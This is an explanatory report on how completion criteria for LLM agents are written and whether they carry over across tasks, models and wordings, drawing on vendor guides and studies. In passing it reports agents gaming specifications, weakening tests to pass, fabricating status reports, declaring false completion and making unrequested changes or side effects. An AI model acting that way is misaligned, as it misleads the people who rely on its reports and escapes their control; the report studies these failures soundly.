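# Completion criteria for LLM agents: whether a clear definition of done carries over to new tasks, tools and wordings

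## What a definition of done is, and what it would mean for one to generalise

A definition of done is a statement, written before work starts, of what must be true for the work to count as finished. Software teams have long written such statements, and companies that sell LLM agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, now recommend the practice to their users. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, advises putting four things in a prompt: the goal, the context, the constraints and a "Done when" line, such as tests passing or a bug no longer reproducing. It also advises users to get one representative task working well and then turn the instructions into a reusable "skill". This relies on instructions that worked on one task also working on others, which is far from obvious.

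### How an agent runs, and what ends the run

The model in an agent only produces text. Tools let that text have effects, such as running a shell command, editing a file or searching the web. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, executes the calls it requests, returns the results and controls when the model runs again.

Anthropic's documentation for a kit for building on its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness passes the request to the model, which calls a tool to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The run ends when the model reports the fix in a message with no tool call.

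The harness ends the loop when the model's output contains no tool call, without checking the files against the request. A user can cap the number of steps or the spending, which halts the run even if the work is unfinished. With no cap, the loop continues until Claude "finishes on its own". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule at OpenAI, where the closing message may be a follow-up question rather than an answer. Anthropic uses "turn" for one pass through the loop, while OpenAI uses it for everything from the user's message to the closing reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. GitHub's command-line agent makes no hidden call to the model to check for completion. It has two signals: a mechanical one that fires whenever the loop ends, and a best-effort one that the model may or may not send when it treats the task as complete.

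If nobody has stated a criterion or attached a check, a task counts as finished at whatever point the model's training makes it likely to stop. Writing a definition of done into the prompt changes the model's input but not its stopping rule. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost. It recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness resends with every request.

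An agent can also stop too early even when it has a good definition of done. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, describes agents that understand the main action of an instruction but lose track of an "except" or an "only if", then conclude that they have succeeded despite visible errors or unmet conditions. This is a false completion, a run that the agent, or whoever else decides, declares finished although the intended result has not been achieved.

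### A term from software teams

In Scrum, a widely used way of organising software work, a definition of done is one standard for every item a team produces. Real Python's *definition of done* gives a sample list that includes reviewed code, passing tests and updated documentation. Acceptance criteria apply to a single item, for example "a valid discount code reduces the cart total", and an item is complete only when it meets both its own criteria and the definition of done. The University of St Andrews' *The difference between acceptance criteria and definition of done* gives the example of a builder with ten houses to build. The definition of done requires every house to be watertight and pass inspection, while a blue mahogany door is an acceptance criterion for house four alone, because its customer wants one.

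The post came out of conversations in which developers confused the two, and agent users confuse them too. OpenAI's guide puts "Done when" in the prompt for one task and "what done means" in AGENTS.md, a standing file of project instructions that Codex loads automatically. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends a "goal mode" for work that needs "a clear definition of done", but there the definition is the goal of a single task. For agents, then, "definition of done" covers both senses. The older distinction still matters for reuse, because a standing definition is designed to apply to new tasks, while the list for Nigel's door applies to another house only if somebody copies it.

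### Criteria, checks and two kinds of error

A definition of done is made up of conditions, called criteria. An outcome criterion is a condition on the finished result, such as "the export opens in a spreadsheet with every invoice present". A process criterion is a condition on how the agent does the work, such as "write a failing test first" or "change no other test file".

A check is the procedure that decides whether a run meets a criterion. It can be a test, a script, a second model's verdict or a person's review. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* asks separately for an outcome, meaning what should be true at the end, and a "verification surface", meaning the test, report or command output that proves it. It is easy to mistake the check for the criterion. For example, a script that counts rows in the invoice export will pass a file with the right number of rows and the wrong amounts. Anthropic's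 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a starker example, in which an agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The results an agent could deliver on a task include a set C that meets the criteria and a set W that the person wanted. The criteria can wrongly pass a result that is in C but not W, or wrongly fail one that is in W but not C. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built an early version of this distinction into a set of toy environments. Each environment had a reward that the agent could observe and a hidden performance function that measured the behaviour its designers intended. The paper calls it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they agree but the agent can still go wrong.

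Wrongful rejection also happens, though it gets less attention than wrongful acceptance. Anthropic reports that a task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, could ask for a script without specifying a file path while the tests looked for it at a particular path, so a correct script saved elsewhere failed. On a simulated airline-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. This is less clearly a wrongful rejection, because the airline that wrote the policy might well place the loophole outside W, and no check can settle whose wishes define W.

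The criterion-intent gap is the share of runs that meet the criteria minus the share that deliver what the person wanted. In symbols:

P(C) − P(W) = P(C and not W) − P(W and not C)

The two errors therefore offset each other. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs meet the criteria and 70 deliver the wanted result. The ten-point gap could come from ten wrongful acceptances and no wrongful rejections, or from 25 wrongful acceptances and 15 wrongful rejections. The gap can be zero even when many runs are misjudged. Researchers estimate the gap by running further checks that the agent never saw, but they can't tell from the estimate alone where the bad results came from. Bad results have at least three sources, each with its own history and remedy.

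### Omission, exploitation and the wrong goal

The simplest source is underspecification, where the criteria leave something out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible, and traces the concern to earlier work in software engineering and machine learning. In the paper's example, a travel adviser's prompt sets the task and the tone but doesn't mention visas, so a traveller who follows the itinerary may be refused entry at the border.

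Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deliberately created such omissions by removing one or two pieces of information from complete tasks, then ran agents on what remained. Some of the removed information concerned the goal, including what counts as completion. On a set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete task at least once in three attempts. It solved 60.5% of them with one piece missing and 38.7% with two missing. The size of this drop depends heavily on selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models could solve and fixed in advance how many of the incomplete versions would be ones that agents consistently failed. They also noticed that a vague phrase such as "an appropriate color" could be worse than deleting the information, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a deletion might have let them recognise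 that something was missing.

Pu and colleagues filtered out omissions that still leave a complete, sensible request. Removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" is one example. An agent that then lists every user has done what the prompt asked, so they class the shortened prompt as a new task. For a person who forgot to type the age range, this is probably the worst case, because nothing in the request would lead an agent to ask about it.

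Specification gaming also starts from a gap in the criteria, but here the agent exploits it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, and had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that such conditions are easy to miss. An agent with an underspecified task guesses what is missing and may guess right, whereas a gaming agent exploits the gap because doing so scores highly. The better an agent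 is at finding high scores, the more likely it is to find this one.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the criteria are correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game where the only reward was ten points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

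They took the term from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), who produced the effect in a language model by prompting alone in *Goal Misgeneralization*. This is closer to how someone instructs an agent. They gave the model, Gopher, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask the user for. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the value once all variables were known. "Goal" here describes only the behaviour; Shah and colleagues do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

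A rough way to tell the cases apart is to apply the criteria, exactly as written, to the bad result. The full list of users and the flipped block both pass, so better criteria can help against omission and exploitation. The CoinRun agent scores nothing and the question about 6 breaks a stated instruction, so goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied cases instead. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

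### What transfer would mean

A definition of done transfers if it improves results in a condition where nobody had tried it. Let s₁ be the share of runs that deliver the wanted result with the definition and s₀ the share without it, other things equal. Transfer means that s₁ − s₀ is positive in the new condition. A high s₁ is not enough, because the model might have done as well without the definition. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts almost perfectly when the prompt left them out. Adding a criterion like that to a definition of done will not improve results, even though the model will almost always meet it.

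The condition can change in three directions:

- Across tasks: criteria written for one bug go on to serve for another bug, another codebase or a market report.
- Across tools and models: the task stays the same, but a different harness, set of tools or model does the work.
- Across wordings: the same conditions appear in other words, or among other instructions.

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again, even on the same case. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. But running the same cases more often would not show whether a definition of done carries over to new tasks, tools or wordings.

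A definition of done may not carry over to new tasks if the tasks used to test it all share a feature that the new ones lack. The CoinRun levels had very different layouts, but the coin was always in the same position, so an agent could get a perfect score by learning either to reach the coin or to run right. Similarly, if a developer tested a travel adviser only on domestic trips, it would seem finished even without the visa rule. Yang and colleagues found that models were least able to supply conditional requirements like this one unprompted, doing so in 22.9% of cases, compared with 41.1% for requirements in general.

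A definition of done that worked with one model may fail with another, because part of the earlier success may have come from the old model's defaults. When Yang and colleagues moved unchanged prompts from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, its answers became 48% less likely to meet an unstated requirement that they be easy to skim. A more capable model doesn't guarantee that the definition will still work. In the same experiments, more capable models supplied more of what the prompt omitted, but Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable optimisers to find more loopholes. We can't tell from the old model's record which effect will be stronger for a particular definition. The models Yang and colleagues used are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the dependence on a model's defaults is less likely to have gone away. Tools matter too,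 because an agent needs to be able to open a spreadsheet to verify that an export opens in one.

The evidence on wording is more indirect. Yang and colleagues gave each prompt a different ten of a task's twenty requirements. How well a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. The study changed the text around a requirement but did not paraphrase the requirement itself. Testing a definition of done in only one phrasing gives no evidence of how it would perform in another.

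## Writing the criteria

A definition of done for an agent can cover five things: the end state, the check that proves the agent reached it, what must not change during the work, when to stop or ask, and the reason for the work. Anthropic and OpenAI spread their advice on these over several guides.

### End state, check and constraints

Claude Code's `/goal` command keeps the agent working until a second model, reading only the conversation, judges that a condition holds. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends three parts for such a condition, starting with one measurable end state, such as a test result, a file count or an empty queue. One of Anthropic's examples is splitting a large file into focused modules until each is under a size budget. An agent can easily measure a module's size, but it is harder to judge whether the module is focused, so the agent could meet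 the budget by cutting the file at arbitrary lines. Making an end state measurable often means replacing what the user cares about with something close to it.

The condition should also state how the agent should prove that it has reached the end state. Anthropic suggests wording such as "`npm test` exits 0", which means that a JavaScript project's test command reports no failures. The second model can't run commands or open files, so the proof has to appear in the agent's own output. This also helps when a person judges the result, because a printed test result gives them evidence to inspect that a final message saying "the export works" doesn't.

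Finally, the condition should state what must not change, for example "no other test file is modified". An agent can usually reach an end state in several ways, some of which the user would object to. It can make a failing test pass by repairing the program or by weakening the test, and the end state, a passing test, is the same in both cases.

Short requests often leave several conditions unstated. An article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, gives the example of a transfer between two bank accounts. If the same request arrives twice, the program must not move the money twice. If the funds are insufficient, both accounts must stay unchanged. The debit and the credit must happen as a single unit. Each condition has a name that a code reviewer can cite, and the full list for the bank's core operations has twenty entries. Many of the added conditions cover what happens when something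 goes wrong, which "let users transfer money" doesn't mention.

### Stopping, asking and giving the reason

An agent also needs instructions for when it can't reach the end state. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* therefore has separate headings for success criteria, which are what must be true before the final answer, and stop rules, which cover when to retry, fall back, abstain, ask or stop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* gives the example of a customer service agent. Success means that the agent has decided eligibility from the available policy and account data, completed any allowed action before replying, and reported what it did and what blocked it. If evidence is missing, the agent should ask for the smallest missing field. OpenAI lists this instruction among the success criteria, though it covers what to do when the agent can't meet them.

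Stop rules matter most for work with no natural end, such as searching. For ordinary questions, OpenAI suggests one broad search, then another only for specific reasons, such as a missing required fact or a user's request for exhaustive coverage. It doesn't count improving an answer's phrasing as a reason to search again. OpenAI also tells developers to rank correctness above saving steps, since an agent that has to be quick could otherwise stop with a wrong answer.

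A cruder rule is to cap the number of turns. Anthropic suggests adding "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal condition. This limits the cost, but it also means the agent can satisfy the condition by running out of turns. The second model could then correctly mark the condition as met with half the work unfinished. Anyone who uses such a clause should probably also require the agent to report whether it finished the work or reached the turn limit.

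Rules about when an agent should ask the user have to guard against both too many questions and too few. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends that the agent pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and can stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions. OpenAI recommends having the agent finish everything it already has authority to do before asking for approval. For a website, this would mean building and testing the new page before asking whether to publish it.

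OpenAI's GPT-6 guide now includes the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but its prompts address behaviour that OpenAI observed in Astra, and OpenAI tells developers to evaluate the prompts with the model they use. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now covers the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and puts advice for individual models ahead of techniques for all models. Stop rules seem especially likely to need rewriting when the model changes, because they correct for how readily a particular model stops.

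The last element is the reason. In Anthropic's template, the user states the larger task, who it is for and what the result will enable them to do before making the request. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 "tends to perform better" with this context, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the reason is the only one of the five elements that can help with a case nobody listed. But the agent has to draw the right inference from it, and no script can check whether a file is useful to an accountant.

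### An invented example: exporting invoices

Suppose a small company has a web application for its invoices, and the manager asks an agent to "add a CSV export of invoices". CSV is a plain-text table format that separates columns with commas. Aalto University's *Requirements, Tasks, and Specifications*, part of a course on software engineering with AI, uses a similar example. It starts from "Make a tool that summarizes grades" and points out that an engineer would first need to ask where the grades come from.

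The manager's first attempt at a definition of done is reasonable:

- The invoices page has an "Export" button that downloads a CSV file.
- The file has one row for every invoice, with its number, date, customer and total.
- A new test covers the export, and all existing tests pass.
- No other page changes.

Three results can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. In the first, the file includes drafts and cancelled invoices because the manager wrote "every invoice", so it overstates the company's sales. In the second, the totals look fine on screen, but they are text such as "EUR 1,250.00", so the accountant's spreadsheet can't add them up. In the third, the button works for everyone who can open the page, so salespeople who normally see only their own customers' invoices can download the whole company's.

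A revised definition might read:

- **End state:** For a chosen date range, the button downloads one row per issued invoice, leaving out drafts and cancelled invoices. The columns, in this order, are number, issue date, customer, net amount, tax, total and currency. Amounts are plain numbers with a decimal point.
- **Check:** One test creates issued, draft and cancelled invoices in two currencies and compares the file with an expected copy. Another logs in as a salesperson and confirms that other people's customers are absent. The agent then exports last quarter from a copy of the real data and shows that the totals for each currency match the quarterly sales report.
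- **Must not change:** Nobody gains access to an invoice that they could not already open. Existing tests and stored invoices stay as they are.
- **Stop or ask:** Ask if the export and the sales report disagree and the data don't settle which is right. Otherwise continue until every check passes, then stop without adding other formats.
- **Reason:** The accountant adds up these files each quarter to prepare the tax return.

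Each of the three bad results now breaks a condition and fails a check. Without the salesperson test, the rule about access would have depended on the agent remembering it. Giving the reason might have prevented the first two mistakes even without the other changes, since drafts don't belong in a tax return and the accountant has to add up the amounts. However, the comparison with an expected copy would reject a usable file whose columns were in a different order, so the revision has to specify the order.

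The revision still misses things. Suppose the file correctly contains the invoice number "00127", but the accountant's spreadsheet reads it as a number and displays 127, which doesn't match the printed invoice. The accountant would notice within seconds, yet nobody thought to write this requirement down. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works there, calls such things "unknown knowns": too obvious to write down, but easy to recognise on sight. He separates them from "unknown unknowns", which the user has not considered at all. For example, the accountant's software might be able to read invoices directly from the application, which would make the export unnecessary.

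Shihipar doesn't think more detail always helps. In his experience, Claude follows overly specific instructions even when it would do better to change course, and fills gaps in vague ones with industry conventions that may not suit the task. He suggests having the agent interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, and building a quick prototype with fake data. A three-row sample file would have exposed the missing zeros before the agent wrote any code. When something unexpected comes up later, he asks the agent to choose the conservative option and log it under "Deviations". The log shows the user which situations the plan didn't cover, though it doesn't prevent wrong guesses.

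### What practitioners report

*Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* (Provencher, September 2026) advises users to define completion before starting a task. Provencher observes that Astra may return for review after a first implementation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept working for a long stretch. If the task includes running the program, inspecting the result and fixing what fails, he recommends saying so in the request. He warns that an old instruction to stop for review after the first implementation will make the model stop earlier.

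Provencher gives no measurements, and he may not be an independent user, since he writes that "we" recently updated the guidance in one of Codex's own tools. The newsletter Creator Economy reports a similar problem, that Astra often explains how to do a task instead of doing it, and suggests an instruction to carry the work through. But it also quotes OpenAI's guide on the same point, so it is only partly independent evidence.

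In March 2026, programmers widely discussed a broader claim, that LLMs work best when users define their acceptance criteria first. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026) recounts the measurements behind it, which come from a programmer who posts as KatanaLarp. KatanaLarp compared SQLite, a common database engine, with a version that an LLM had rewritten in the programming language Rust. The rewrite compiled, passed all its tests and could read and write SQLite's files. But looking up a row by its primary key, the identifier that databases use to find a record quickly, was 20,171 times slower than in the original.

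This example illustrates well what a set of tests can miss. A criterion such as "a lookup takes at most twice as long as in SQLite" would have exposed the fault at once. The example is much weaker evidence that the criterion would have led the model to write a fast database, because the measurement compares two databases, not two ways of prompting. To support that claim, someone would have to give the same model the same task several times with the criteria and several times without them.

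Most practitioners' reports can show that a failure happens and suggest a remedy worth testing, but they can't show how much the remedy helps, because they have no comparison group from which to estimate s₀, the share of good results without a definition of done. People who write careful criteria probably also plan more, know the code better and review the result more closely, any of which could explain their success. The reported cases are also unlikely to be representative, because a database that is 20,171 times slower attracts more readers than an adequate one would, and few people write about a one-line request that worked.

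### Stated requirements and delivered software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled comparison using 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, a second model that is given the full requirements. When the agent decides it has asked enough, two separate runs start from the same conversation. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass hidden acceptance tests. In the other, it answers questions about the client's requirements. The tasks have 512 requirements in total, each with its own question and its own tests.

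For two of the nine models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could learn before it began coding. The percentages below are the share of tasks where the software passed every test.

| Model | No contact with the client | Questions to the client | Complete requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the value of asking. The tests call the software with particular inputs and outputs, so an agent that never learned these details could write a sensible program and still fail. This problem has less effect on the comparison between asking questions and having complete requirements, because Li and colleagues instructed the agents to ask about such details. Complete requirements added 26 percentage points for Luna and 32 for Flash, which is good evidence that stating requirements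 in full improves results, at least for these two inexpensive models. But the "complete" requirements came from the same analysis that produced the tests, so they covered everything the tests would examine, whereas the manager with the invoices has no list of everything that will be checked.

Agents also stopped asking too soon. Excluding unusually short and long conversations, they finished with full information on an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements omitted from the request, depending on the model. Letting the agents ask more questions while coding lowered Luna's score from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the agents confused superseded assumptions with current requirements. The result supports settling the criteria before work starts. It is only weak evidence against Shihipar's view that some problems become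 apparent only during the work, because the requirements in these tasks were fixed from the beginning.

In the paired runs, agents tended to meet more of the requirements that they understood. Across the nine models, the software passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, 73% to 88% of those it had explained only in part, and 34% to 68% of those it got wrong or couldn't answer. The 68% is imprecise because it comes from GPT-6 Astra, which gave just 19 wrong answers. These results don't prove that better understanding caused better software, since some requirements are presumably harder both to explain and to build.

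Many failures came after a correct explanation. For each model, correct explanations with failing code made up 6% to 8% of all requirements. Astra failed few requirements, so these cases were about two-thirds of its failures, compared with about a third of Luna's. A clearer statement would do little to prevent them, because the agent could already say what the client wanted. Astra may have had some advantage in this test, since Li and colleagues used it to help write the requirements, questions and tests.

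Small failure rates also add up when a task has several requirements. Astra met 88.5% of the requirements in an average task, but only 67 of its 100 tasks passed every test. Each task had about five requirements, so if failures were independent, only about 54 tasks would have passed. The failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks. Even so, an agent can meet nearly nine in ten criteria while a third of its finished products are unacceptable to the client.

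In one of its failures, Luna explained a requirement correctly but wrote code that violated it. The client wanted malformed historical data to raise an error, and a valid but empty history to return empty results. Luna's program began by converting whatever it received into a list. This turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so the program returned empty results when it should have raised an error. The program would have passed a check that used only well-formed histories. Li and colleagues recommend turning each clarified requirement into concrete checks that include boundary cases like this one.

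## Choosing between criteria for the result and rules for the process

The revised definition for the invoice export mostly describes the file the manager wants. The manager could also have told the agent how to work, for example to read the billing code first, write each test before the code it covers, and run every test after each change. OpenAI and Anthropic now advise users to give fewer such instructions.

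In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and letting the model decide how to reach it. As an example of what to avoid, it gives a prompt that tells the model to inspect A, then B, then compare every field, then think through every exception before choosing a tool. OpenAI says earlier models needed such steps to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 they can add noise, narrow the search for a solution or produce mechanical answers. Anthropic makes a similar claim about skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. It warns that skills developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of the output. Neither company gives measurements to support its claims.

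The advice is plausible, because every prescribed step contains a guess about the task. A capable model would probably have taken the step anyway if the guess is right, but it may follow the step and do worse if the guess is wrong. As models improve, they benefit less from right guesses but can still be misled by wrong ones.

But some of what people want doesn't show in the result. Suppose two agents deliver identical, correct invoice exports. One tried its code on a copy of the data, while the other used the live system and emailed a test file to a customer. Both files pass every check. The manager could add "no customer has received an email" as an outcome criterion, but would have to think of every other side effect as well. The process rule "Send nothing outside the test system" covers them all. Checking the result can also miss dishonest reporting, since an agent that never ran the tests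 can claim that they pass and happen to be right.

OpenAI's guide allows such rules. It reserves words like "never" for true invariants, such as safety rules and actions that should never happen. Its prompt template also lists limits on side effects under "Constraints".

Process rules also vary in how easy they are to check. A reviewer can verify "change no other test file" after the run by comparing the files, but "write the failing test first" may leave no trace in the finished code, so checking it requires a record of the run.

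### Anthropic's internal tests

For long runs with Fable 5, Anthropic suggests giving the agent two process rules. The agent should check each claim in a progress report against a tool result from the same session, and it should say explicitly when something is unverified. Anthropic says these rules "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports in its own testing, even on tasks designed to elicit them.

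The other rule limits scope. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model sometimes fixes nearby code, extends behaviour that the task didn't mention, or commits more test files than the change warrants. The suggested instruction tells it to report such fixes and extensions as follow-ups instead, and to add permanent tests only if the task asks for them or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change. Anthropic claims that with this instruction, unrequested additions and committed test code "drop substantially with no measurable change in task ...".

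Anthropic publishes no data for either claim. "Nearly eliminated" could mean a fall from 40% of reports to 1%, or from 3% to 0.1%, and a user would care far more about the first. Tasks designed to provoke fabrication probably also exaggerate the rule's effect in ordinary work. The significance of "no measurable change" depends on how many tasks Anthropic ran, because a small test could easily miss a loss of several percentage points. Even if the scope result is accurate, this rule would have looked useless in a study of process rules that measured only task success.

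### Instruction files

Project instruction files like AGENTS.md often contain process rules, such as which tool installs packages or which command runs the tests. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. They ran four pairings of agent and model on each task with the developers' file, with an LLM-generated file, and with no file, then tested the resulting code.

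The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated ones lowered it by 2%. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The generated files also made runs 23% more expensive on average.

The instructions in the files changed how the agents worked but didn't clearly improve what they delivered. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files.

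The study's design may hide some of the file's benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each task as a detailed description with the expected behaviour and a specification, which probably left less for the file to add. Tests may also miss some of the benefit, because a developer who asks for a naming convention wants it followed whether or not any test depends on it.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models, using 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the project's context file and 55.6% with it. Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. This is weak evidence that the files have no effect, because Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

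Khatri's look at the near misses is more informative. One task required the program to refresh a login token proactively, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. A project-wide file would be unlikely to include this requirement, but a definition of done for that task could.

One instruction does seem to have saved time. The file for opshin, a compiler project, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the whole suite an average of 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, and took about 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri calls this exploratory, since it rests on five tasks and Codex showed no such effect. In a project with fast tests, the same warning would needlessly discourage the agent from running them.

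### Working test-first

The rule to write tests before code isn't tied to any tool or project, so it could go into the definition of done for almost any program. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tried it on 100 real software issues with a small model that runs on consumer hardware. The study counted both fixed issues and regressions, meaning tests that passed before the agent's change and failed after it. A third version of the prompt added a map showing which tests relate to which source files.

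| Instructions | Issues fixed | Previously passing tests that broke | Patches that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 31% | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 30.2% |
| Test-first rule | 31% | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 33.3% |
| Test-first rule and test map | 29% | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check but don't need to be taught test-driven development. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. A survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the three rates have different denominators, and that the map reduced the share of broken tests without reducing the share of patches that broke something. A few patches also account for most of the broken tests. With the test-first rule, three patches broke 603 of the 799 tests, and the default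 prompt had produced no patch for two of those issues. With the default prompt, a single patch broke 322 of the 562. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

In *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on software writer Martin Fowler's website, the author had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, build a small, a medium and a larger program. Some runs included instructions for full test-driven development, in which the model writes one failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies up and repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without knowing which instructions had produced them.

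In Opus's comparison, test-driven development had no clear advantage, and the other solutions more often placed slightly higher. The test-driven runs used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, but this overstates the extra cost because most of those tokens were probably cheap re-reads of earlier text. The experiment was small, with ten test-driven solutions and six without test instructions, and the author let Opus decide almost entirely what "quality" meant.

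The test-driven agent didn't implement behaviours it hadn't thought to test. Two test-driven versions of the medium program crashed on malformed input instead of returning an error, and another lacked one of the required validation checks. In the runs without the rule, the agent worked out the whole design, including edge cases, before writing any code. This contrast comes from Opus's reading of the transcripts, so it is a hypothesis, but it would explain these failures. An agent that writes only enough code to pass its next test is treating its own tests as the definition of done, so any requirement it forgets to test is left out of the product, even if the user stated it.

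The tests weren't always independent of the code, either. In one case they ran the program to produce the "expected" answer, so they were comparing the program with itself. Developers usually watch a test fail first to prove that it can catch a fault, but the author points out that this proves little unless somebody checks why it failed.

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a different method that is also called test-driven development. Agents built 20 web applications, and in every condition they received the same requirements and acceptance tests. In three of the conditions, the agent could also have the application tried out in a browser against those tests and then repair what failed. With Sonnet 4.6, the average score was 67.8% without this feedback, 83.2% or 84.6% when the harness enforced a fixed cycle of testing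 and repair, and 91.5% when the agent decided when to test.

No agent had to write tests, let alone write them first, so the gain can't come from such a requirement. It more likely comes from feedback on criteria the agent already had, together with the chance to try again. Some of it may also come from fitting the application to the tests, because Liang and colleagues used the same tests for the final score. In practice, a definition of done that states the result helps much more when the agent can check whether it has reached that result.

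The results for a weaker model, Qwen3.5, give some support to OpenAI's view that older models needed more guidance. When Qwen3.5 also judged its own test runs, only the strictest procedure, one feature at a time, raised its score. But the rise was 4.8 points, which could be chance with only 20 applications.

### Written skills

The two largest experiments on skills seem to contradict each other. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills that people had selected for the tasks raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software work, each on ten requirements. Agents passed an average of 76.6% of checks without the skills and 76.9% with them.

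The field explains part of this. In SkillsBench, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models presumably saw the relevant procedures more often in training. Li and colleagues also rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, which inflates the average gain. Their figure is a fair estimate of what a well-matched skill can do, while Han's is closer to what someone would get by installing a public one.

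Of the 98 skills in Han's study, four helped significantly and two did significant harm. The chosen significance threshold could produce about five such results by chance even if none of the skills had any effect. The largest gain, 17.7 points, is probably real, because it appeared with all four pairings of agent and model and has an obvious cause. The skill directs the agent to a particular library for handling configuration, and half the runs without the skill wrote their own code. However, Han and colleagues had derived the requirements from the skill itself, so the requirements included using that library. The gain might be much smaller for a user who didn't care which library the agent used.

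The harmful cases support Anthropic's warning about prescriptive skills. One skill lowered the score by 17 points. The transcripts also show agents following a skill's templates even when these contradicted the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in a different place. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, notes a similar pattern in an earlier edition of SkillsBench, where skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 points, was on work that the model already did well and where the skill's guidance conflicted with the model's approach.

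Asking the agent to write its own process rules before it starts doesn't seem to help. When Li and colleagues tried this with three pairings, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than those of agents with no skill. *FinSkillBench* (2026) reports that agents working on investment management nearly always loaded the skills they had written but rarely became more accurate.

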